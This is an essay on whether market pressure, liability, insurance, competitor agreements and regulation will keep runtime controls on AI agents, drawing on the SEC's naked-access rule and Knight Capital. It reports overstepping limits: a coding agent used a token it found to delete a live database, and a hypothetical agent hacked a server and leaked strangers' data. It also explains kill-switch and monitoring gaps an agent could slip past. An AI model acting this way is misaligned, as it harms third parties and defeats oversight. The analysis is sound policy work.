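A harder problem is that the agency holds the main copy and might alter it to avoid blame. To detect changes without storing any text, the developer could keep only a fingerprint of each request and reply. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the text. The developer could then check any transcript the agency later produced against the fingerprints. This wouldn't help if the agency had deleted everything, and the contract would have to allow the developer to keep fingerprints.

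The EU's approach is compatible with customers' preference for keeping their own records. A developer can comply and still offer zero retention, so it loses few sales. But the logging duty doesn't restore the developer's ability to connect suspicious requests from several customers. The Act also might not have required anyone to keep a log if the agent had been booking travel instead of screening applicants.

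### The conflict with data protection

A full log of the recruitment agent would contain thousands of CVs, including those of people who never got an interview. The GDPR limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. It also lets the organisation process only the data it needs for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation.

The AI Act doesn't override these rules. The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, so the agency can justify keeping the records that the Act requires. But because Article 12 is vague, the agency can't easily show that it needs to store whole CVs. The maximum fines also give it a reason to store less. The maximum for breaching the GDPR's basic principles is 4% of a company's worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, compared with 3% or €15 million for breaching the AI Act's logging duties.

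As a compromise, the agency could keep tool calls, approvals and times for six months, with codes in place of names, but delete the full text after 30 days unless someone raised an alarm. A thief would then find 30 days of CVs instead of six months' worth. However, investigators who discovered the leak in the third month would no longer have the hidden instruction. The agency could reduce that risk by keeping the full text for six months where the agent had done something irreversible, such as sending files outside the company.

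Regulators could make such a compromise safer for companies to adopt. The Act already requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, and these could specify which records an agent's log needs and when a company should delete the text. Guidelines can't change the GDPR, but they would give a company much better grounds for arguing that it needed the data. Lawmakers could also settle the question directly in a separate package of changes to EU data and cybersecurity law. Freshfields (2026) reports that the package is still under negotiation, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027, some months before the first logging duties take effect.

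## Buyers, insurers and contracts that ask for control

A company that can demand records from its AI supplier can also ask for the power to stop the supplier's product. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, some companies already ask vendors for such terms. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says a company can't simply shut down a misbehaving program that runs on someone else's machines. Large companies also don't always know when a vendor has switched on an AI feature in software they already use.

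Bhargava doesn't say how many companies have obtained such a clause or what they paid for it. Even so, these customers are asking for a control, contrary to the simplest account of commercial pressure, in which customers only ask for controls to be removed.

A contractual right to have the product stopped may be worth little unless the contract also settles who can give the order, how quickly the vendor must obey, whether slowing the product down would be enough, and who pays for a false alarm. Bhargava adds that customers need their own rules for when to intervene, or they may cripple a product they have paid for.

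### How one stopping product works

Other customers buy tools that let them stop an agent themselves, such as MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which cuts an agent off from its model.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes how a customer can quarantine an agent. The customer gives each agent an identity in its login system. Every request the agent sends to a model carries a signed token that identifies the agent and the person it is working for. The request goes through a "model proxy", a program that checks the token and forwards the request. A detection tool flags the agent for signs of trouble, such as leaked personal data or an attempt to gain extra privileges. An administrator then reads the history and either clears the flags or quarantines the agent. The proxy blocks a quarantined agent's requests until an administrator restores access.

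MuleSoft advertises a more complete stop than its documentation describes. It claims in one post that a stop instantly revokes the agent's tokens and blocks the credentials it relies on, and in another that no proxy in the system will carry a quarantined agent's traffic. The documentation describes only a block at the proxies where the customer has installed the kill-switch policy, and only on gateways that the customer runs itself. An agent with another route to a model could keep operating.

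Revoking credentials can also take time. Okta, which sells login software, offers a manual kill switch that stops an agent from getting new tokens. Tokens the agent already holds keep working until they expire, unless an administrator revokes them separately. If tokens last an hour, the agent may keep its access for most of an hour after someone uses the switch.

Even an immediate stop can come too late. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem at PocketOS, a small car rental software company. The agent found a token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. This took nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), and the newest surviving copy was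 three months old. No administrator could have reviewed a flag in that time, so a token with narrower permissions, or one the agent couldn't read, would have protected PocketOS better.

The product is more useful against slower faults, such as an agent that leaks data for hours or runs up a huge bill. MuleSoft argues that operators will act on suspicion if a false alarm wastes only seconds, but restoring the agent doesn't bring back anything it has deleted.

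### Whether businesses hold agents back

Sinch, a communications company, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries (*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*). About 74% said their organisation had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. Exposure of customer data was the most common trigger, and in 16% of cases nobody could work out what had gone wrong.

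The share was higher, at 81%, among organisations with the most mature governance, which may notice more faults or run more agents. Either way, most of these businesses found at least one agent they could do without.

There is some evidence that a lack of control also limits how businesses use agents. Deloitte found that 70% of the leaders it surveyed didn't feel they could trust and govern agents, and that only 15% had several agents working together at scale, often on low-risk work. But 72% complained of poor data and 67% of cost and complexity, so control was one of three obstacles they mentioned about equally often.

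Other surveys suggest that most businesses go ahead anyway. In a separate Deloitte survey, about 80% of organisations lacked mature controls for agents, yet 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* concludes from surveys in June 2026 that businesses knowingly deployed agents before the controls were ready. Oriserve's *573 Enterprise Leaders, Five Tech Layers, One Verdict* reports from the same surveys that 66% of the 573 respondents let agents go into use without human review or were working towards it, but only 5% fully trusted the automated tests they would rely on instead.

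Many of these businesses now plan to buy the controls they skipped. VentureBeat asked about five kinds of control, including identity and evaluation, and for each kind 57% to 68% of businesses planned to change or add a vendor within a year. Past incidents may be driving this. In Rallies' *IBM Study*, 2,000 technology executives said their organisations had an average of 54 incidents involving agents in the previous year, about nine of them severe.

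IBM and Sinch both sell products to businesses that use AI, and businesses that plan to buy a control may not end up buying it. Still, the surveys are fairly consistent with each other. They suggest that businesses deploy agents first and pay for control later, rather than steadily giving up control or refusing to use agents until they are safe.

### Who pays for an agent's acts

Demand for control should grow if businesses have to pay for the harm their agents do. Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame the software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a traveller about a discount, was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal disagreed and awarded the traveller C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

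In that case, the deployer had to pay, not the model's developer. Developers often use contracts to try to keep liability with the deployer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine which company ultimately bears a loss, but it doesn't stop an injured person outside the contract from suing the developer.

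American courts have not settled how much liability a vendor should bear for harm. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied employers with screening software. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida court let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. Neither ruling decided whether the company was liable.

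The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled the other way in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon called this illegal access to its computers. The court held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that Comet acts on Amazon only when a user directs it to. The ruling lifted a temporary ban but didn't end the case. If other courts follow its reasoning, an agent's maker will be less liable under hacking law, at least when a user told the agent to act.

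Hacking laws also generally require intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing, so companies have some reason not to monitor their agents. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would expose developers and deployers to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack. Two lawsuits over OpenAI's runaway agents test existing law. In one, Florida's attorney general is asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved.

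Negligence law gives companies a better reason to keep controls. The British law firm Stewarts writes in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a claimant will probably have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to an AI agent's attack.

Suppose a company's agents do an average of $1 million of harm to outsiders each year, and a monitoring and stopping system that costs $200,000 would prevent half of it. If the company had to pay for all harm regardless of fault, the system would save it $500,000. If it had to pay only when it lacked reasonable controls, and a court would accept this system as reasonable, the system would save it the full $1 million. But if victims could trace only one incident in twenty to the company, the savings would fall to $25,000 and $50,000, both less than the system costs. The incentive from liability therefore depends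 on records that show whose agent did what.

### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

Insurance can weaken this incentive, because a fully insured company no longer bears the loss, but it can also strengthen it. Suppose the company in the example insures against the $1 million of harm, and the insurer charges 30% more than the losses it expects. If the insurer can verify that the control works, the premium falls from $1.3 million to $650,000, and the saving more than covers the cost of a $200,000 system. If it can't, the premium stays at $1.3 million.

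Many insurers have so far moved to exclude AI risk instead of pricing it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that nobody yet knew in July how many insurers would use the standard clauses, and that AIG told a regulator it had no immediate plans to apply the exclusion it had requested. Customers may also resist the exclusions. The head of Marsh, one of the largest insurance brokers, warned that broad exclusions could create uncertainty (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

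An AI exclusion in an insurance policy makes a solvent business pay for more of the harm, so it should raise demand for controls if the business knows about the exclusion. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, as saying that many businesses don't know about theirs.

Cyber insurers have been more willing to cover AI, but often for much less than the policy's main limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for attacks by intruders, so a company whose own agent deletes its data with a valid token may get nothing. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy for such cases to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow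 as AI Agents Create New Risks* says that it covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval.

Insurers are also beginning to distinguish supervised AI from AI that runs with little or no oversight. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests they ask whether a named person is accountable for each system and what stops agents from accessing data they don't need. Businesses with poor answers may pay more for cover or lose it.

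A vendor can answer some of these questions with a certificate such as AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements for AI agents. They include monitoring, alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person, and a way to intervene, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The coding company Lovable obtained the certificate in August 2026, with insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) presents this as an effort to win over corporate purchasing departments.

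The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that one firm writes the AIUC-1 requirements, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The firm's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. But the vendor chooses which agent to submit, so a buyer has to check that the certificate covers the agent it is buying.

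### Where the customer's interest ends

These tools and contracts mostly protect a customer from its own agents. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a case from a Singapore working group's discussion paper that shows the limits of this protection. A woman tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down, so the agent hacks into it and gets the data, but leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

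If the agent had leaked her own bank details, she would have wanted an alarm, a way to stop it quickly and a record of what happened, just as a cautious developer would. A switch she controlled would have served both of them. But she got the result she asked for and strangers suffered the loss, so she has little reason to pay for a check that would have prevented it.

Suppose one such booking in 10,000 leads to a break-in that costs strangers $5,000. The expected harm is 50 cents per booking, none of which the user bears. A user who makes 200 bookings a year has a 2% chance of causing a break-in that year and may never learn of it. If users of the same model make a million bookings a day, there are about 100 break-ins a day. The developer could notice that pattern if it were allowed to see the requests, and it could stop every copy of the model, while the user can stop only her own agent.

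She may also object if the developer pauses the model, because that would cancel her bookings over a fault that has never harmed her. A business with the same objection might use its contract to secure the right to stop its own agent and to limit the developer's right to stop the model.

The two kinds of control do share some mechanisms. If customers require a vendor to be able to suspend one account or disable one tool, the developer can use the same switches to contain a fault. MuleSoft says its customers can switch all their agents from one developer's model to another's with a single change, which would give them a fallback during a pause.

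Insurers have a broader interest than any single customer, because they may have to pay many customers at once when a shared model fails. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $25 million. If they all come from a fault in one shared model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

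An insurer in this position would benefit from a developer that could detect the fault early and stop the model for everyone. The insurer could offer lower premiums to customers of developers that keep this ability, which would give businesses a financial reason to pay for it when they otherwise would not. But some insurers have instead excluded failures that affect many customers at once, so they have no reason to reward a developer for preventing one.

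## Agreements and common rules among competitors

An insurer can reward a developer for keeping a control, but it can't stop the developer's rivals from selling a faster product without one. If every developer has to keep the control, no rival can win customers by dropping it, so keeping it is much less of a commercial disadvantage.

Suppose a runtime check costs a developer 1 cent per task in computing and 2 cents in business lost to rivals that don't run it. The check is worth 1.5 cents to the developer, because it prevents some harm the developer would have to pay for and because some customers value it. A developer acting alone drops the check, since it costs 3 cents in total. If all its rivals run the check too, the cost falls to 1 cent, and every developer does better than if they had all dropped it. Society loses nothing when the 2-cent loss ends, because that loss only moved business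 from one developer to another.

However, a developer would do even better by secretly leaving such an agreement. It would gain a net 1.5 cents per task, because it would save 1 cent and win 2 cents of business from its rivals but lose the 1.5 cents the check was worth. At a billion tasks a month, that comes to $15 million a month. In this case, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, trust isn't enough, and the companies have to change the payoffs.

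An agreement also can't keep developers from losing business if customers respond to a slow check by using fewer agents or by running an open-weights model themselves.

### What an agreement needs

Developers first have to agree on what counts as keeping a control. A company could claim to require human approval even if people pressed the approval button without reading, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did. A better definition would specify a result, such as the share of planted dangerous commands that the approval step must stop, and let each company decide how to achieve it.

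Some controls are easy to check from outside. Anyone can buy an agent and see whether it asks for approval by default or remembers earlier sessions. Testers posing as customers can find out whether a blocking check works. But testers can't see whether staff review records afterwards, or whether the developer could pause the model within an hour. Inspectors can check those only by getting access to the company or watching it rehearse.

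The penalty for leaving must exceed what a developer can gain before anyone notices. In the example, a developer that secretly dropped the check for six months would gain $90 million. If inspectors noticed within a month, it would gain only $15 million, and a much smaller penalty would deter it. Bad publicity is also a penalty, but probably a weak one if the check protected strangers rather than customers.

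Competitors who make such an agreement may also break antitrust law. American law forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably, and a good motive is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Agreeing on how to test a check is probably less risky than agreeing to delay new models, because a delay limits what customers can buy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Lawmakers could exempt particular safety agreements, or a regulator could impose the same rule on every company, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

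### A precedent from electronic trading

A regulator did this for American stockbrokers. Only registered brokers and people associated with them can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund usually trades through a broker. The broker's computers can check each order before passing it on, for instance against the customer's credit limit. By the late 2000s, some brokers were letting fast traders skip these checks and send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, an arrangement known as "naked" access.

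The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned naked access in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which explains the rule, cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of average daily trading in American shares. One broker put the share between 10% and 38%.

A faulty trading program could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. In the SEC's example, a program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, places $720 million of orders in two minutes. In September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm briefly pushed Google's share price down by as much as 93%.

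Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the danger. The SEC warned that without a rule they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. The SEC knew the industry well, and its argument is almost the same as the one about AI developers. But the warning was a prediction, and the SEC did not report how many brokers had already given in.

The rule requires brokers to check each order automatically before it reaches the exchange and to block any that exceeds preset credit or capital limits or appears to be a mistake. With limited exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself, so it can't rely on a customer's promise to be careful. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro compared naked access to giving your car keys to a friend without a licence and letting him drive alone (SEC, 2010).

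The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would spend $114.4 million to set up their controls and $112.9 million a year, or about $82,000 each, to run them. Some brokers thought this was far too low, and one expected to pay more than $2 million a year. The SEC accepted that the checks would add delay and might reduce trading. But every broker would have to run them, so a customer couldn't avoid them by moving to a rival.

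Companies bound by a rule have good reason to want their competitors bound too. Under the first draft of the SEC's rule, orders from non-broker firms that traded directly on some private venues would have escaped the checks. Nine of the responses to the draft discussed this gap, and none defended it. The SEC closed it by making the venues' operators responsible for the checks.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

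A common rule doesn't guarantee that anyone's checks will work. Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight updated the software on its order router in July 2012 but missed one of eight servers, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

On 1 August, new orders set off the old program. A 2005 change had left it unable to detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

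Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working.

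Rule 15c3-5 had been fully in force for eight months. Knight had assessed its compliance mainly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked, so it did not notice that it lacked a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the risk of losses gave the company a much stronger reason to prevent the accident than the risk of a fine. The fault was also in Knight's own router, not in an arrangement that let a customer skip checks. Competition is a poor explanation for a mistake like this, and a common rule can't be expected to prevent it unless somebody also looks for missing controls.

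### Where the comparison fails

Anyone who wanted to trade on an exchange needed a broker, and American brokers answered to a single national regulator, the SEC. It could estimate how many brokers its rule would affect. No authority can set rules for all AI developers, who sell across borders, and nobody can list everyone who runs an open-weights model.

Trading losses are also easier to measure. Knight's losses were known in dollars within the hour, and exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades. When an agent breaks into a company's computers, it may take weeks to find out whose agent it was, and the theft of data can't be undone. The broker was legally responsible for every order under its identifier, while courts are still deciding how much responsibility an AI developer bears.

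The checks are also simpler. A computer can compare an order with a credit limit in a tiny fraction of a second. Checking an agent's action may require judging what the user wanted, so developers would find it harder to agree on what counts as a good check.

### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have relied mostly on voluntary promises about how they develop and release models. As announced, none of the main promises limits what a deployed agent may remember or requires a person to approve its actions.

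In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta promised to publish safety policies with thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. The second promise covers the decision to release a model, and arguably the decision to keep offering one. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and there was no penalty for breaking the agreement. Some companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their policies.

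Anthropic had already gone further on its own by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the racing model, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. It is also some of the clearest evidence that a developer can't easily keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage when its competitors haven't made the same promise. Even without the pledge, Anthropic paused some training that summer.

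The pledge concerned development, as did most of Amodei's proposals in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

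The embedded evaluators matter most for runtime control. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows the deployment and safeguard practices it claims to follow, and to report incidents. They could find out whether a monitor was running, or whether staff could pause a model as quickly as the company said. But a company that never promised to require approval can stop requiring it without breaking a promise. Evaluators who only confirmed that existing controls worked would also repeat Knight's mistake, so they need the freedom to look for missing controls.

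Anthropic took the first step without waiting for others, giving outside evaluators access that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported as permanent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding those abilities would delay a release without adding any control to models already in use.

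*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. A company's own account is weaker evidence than a report from its evaluators. Evaluators also need to be able to return and check repairs, since METR and Redwood found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring but hadn't verified that the company had fixed it.

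Amodei also believes that good practices can spread without an agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him saying that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in. If Amodei is right, engineers' preferences could give a developer a reason to keep a control that customers won't pay for. However, those preferences weren't enough to protect Anthropic's own 30-day retention rule when business customers objected.

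The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Internal controls could include monitoring or the ability to pause a model, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor may be able to discover that a company has weakened a control, but rivals would have to rely on bad publicity to punish the company.

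### Technical standards for agents

Work on technical standards provides more of the detail on runtime control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of the same exchange as the definition of interruptibility. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

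Several of the principles match controls that customers find inconvenient. Human oversight covers approval, and interruptibility includes pausing. Auditability and runtime assurance support monitoring, and least privilege limits an agent to the access it needs. No principle is specifically about memory, although memory makes an agent hard to reset.

These principles could give competitors the shared definition they need, though it is not yet complete. Bengio and colleagues find that workable tools already exist for some of the principles, while methods for systems of many agents are still a subject of research. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Better standards alone won't provide those incentives.

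Companies readily adopt other technical standards because those standards help sell products. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced, and Google's Agent2Agent are shared formats that let agents work with tools and with each other. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if such standards make agents very easy to connect, businesses may adopt agents faster than anyone can build the safety systems for them. They propose keeping markets of agents separate from the open internet and real financial systems, with a person checking outputs before they affect anything outside.

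The common formats might also help with enforcement. Just as a stock exchange can turn away a firm that isn't a member, a bank or payment network could refuse an agent whose requests didn't include signed proof that an agreed check had run. This would work with any model, including an open one. But a bank that did this would lose business to banks that accepted every agent, so banks would face the same problem as developers unless they all adopted the rule.

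### Who gains from a common rule

Common rules can protect the companies that already lead a market. Some who wrote to the SEC feared that its rule would drive out small trading firms and leave fewer brokers offering access. The SEC agreed that the costs could be a greater burden for small and medium-sized brokers. At its average estimate of $82,000 a year, a broker with revenue of $10 million would spend 0.8% of it on the controls, while one with revenue of $1 billion would spend less than 0.01%.

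The same would be true of embedded evaluators. If a team cost $5 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with about 40 minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with annual sales of $50 million would spend a tenth of its revenue. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when he published his September essay, and a company near the front has an interest in a rule that makes it harder for rivals to catch up.

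A company's commercial motive for supporting a rule doesn't make the rule bad, but it is a reason to examine which rule the company wants. Limits on the pace of development are especially suspect because they can keep the leading companies ahead. Runtime controls leave more room for newcomers, who can buy a monitor from another company, as the SEC expected small brokers to do with their checks. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, but that could leave the same gap as the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test.

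Delay also harms the public. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing progress by a year would lead to many preventable deaths. His own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He still argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the extra time would help, and nobody has measured either.

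A runtime rule would delay fewer new abilities, but it could lock in a poor method. If coding companies had agreed in 2025 that a person must approve every command, they couldn't have switched to automatic reviewers, which stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tests. A rule that required a result rather than a method would have allowed the switch, but inspectors would have to run tests to enforce it instead of just checking that a product has an approval button.

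Other critics think the companies ask too little of themselves. thezvi argues that even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example are "woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build powerful AI itself to set that example. Developers who write their own common standard also have a reason to choose one they already meet. They would then lose no sales by signing it, but the only control it would add is to make it harder for one of them to back out later.
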